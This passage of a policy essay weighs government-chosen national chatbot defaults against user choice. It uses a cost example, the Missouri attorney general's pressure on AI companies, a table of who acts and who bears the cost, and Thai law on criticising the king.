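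The economic argument for regional defaults assumes that each region chooses what suits its residents, but a government may choose what suits itself. Suppose a country has 1,000 chatbot users, and a default that follows the official political line is worth 1 dollar a month to 300 of them and costs the other 700 2 dollars a month each. Together the users lose 1,100 dollars a month, but the government may still impose the default because it expects less criticism.

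If the ordinary version remains available and switching costs 50 cents a month, the 700 lose only 350 dollars, and the users' net loss falls to 50 dollars. This option helps less if local law also limits what the ordinary version may output. Albergotti notes that people can turn to open models, which governments find harder to control.

A defender of national versions could reply that a default chosen in California does not represent Emiratis either, and that AI writing suggestions already push some users towards Western styles. These are good reasons to let people in the Emirates have a different default, but weaker reasons to let their government choose it for them, particularly on questions about the government.

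Governments can also apply pressure without an official order. Missouri's attorney general threatened to investigate major AI companies if they did not hand over data about alleged political bias, according to the online magazine Persuasion. If a company responded by changing its shared model, the change would reach users far outside Missouri, who might never learn the reason for it.

### Who acted, and who bore the cost

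| Complaint | Who acted | Who bears the cost | Does separation help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong picture from Gemini | Google | The user who asked | Yes, if the model follows instructions |
| Harm from pictures other people share | Google and the people who share them | Viewers, if the pictures mislead them | No |
| Refusal to criticise a foreign leader | The provider, perhaps influenced by foreign law | Users in countries where the criticism is legal | Yes, if the provider limits any legal restriction to the country concerned |
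| State media in training data | The state that controls the media, and the provider that trains on it | People who ask in that language, wherever they live | Only with differently trained weights |
| Blocked posts in Turkey | A Turkish court | People in Turkey who wanted to read them | It protects readers abroad |
| A government's political line in a national version | The government and the provider | Citizens who want something else | Only if they can choose another version |

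If a provider had to follow Thai law, separation by country would let Amy get a flyer about the Thai king, but a critic in Bangkok still could not get one. A provider that refused to apply the law would serve both of them until Thailand blocked its chatbot, and the critic would then lose the rest of the service too. Social media companies already face this choice and sometimes hide a post in one country while leaving it visible elsewhere. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to publish how they respond to government demands and to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer. The critic would still not get her flyer, but she would know that the law was the reason and could look for another way to make one.
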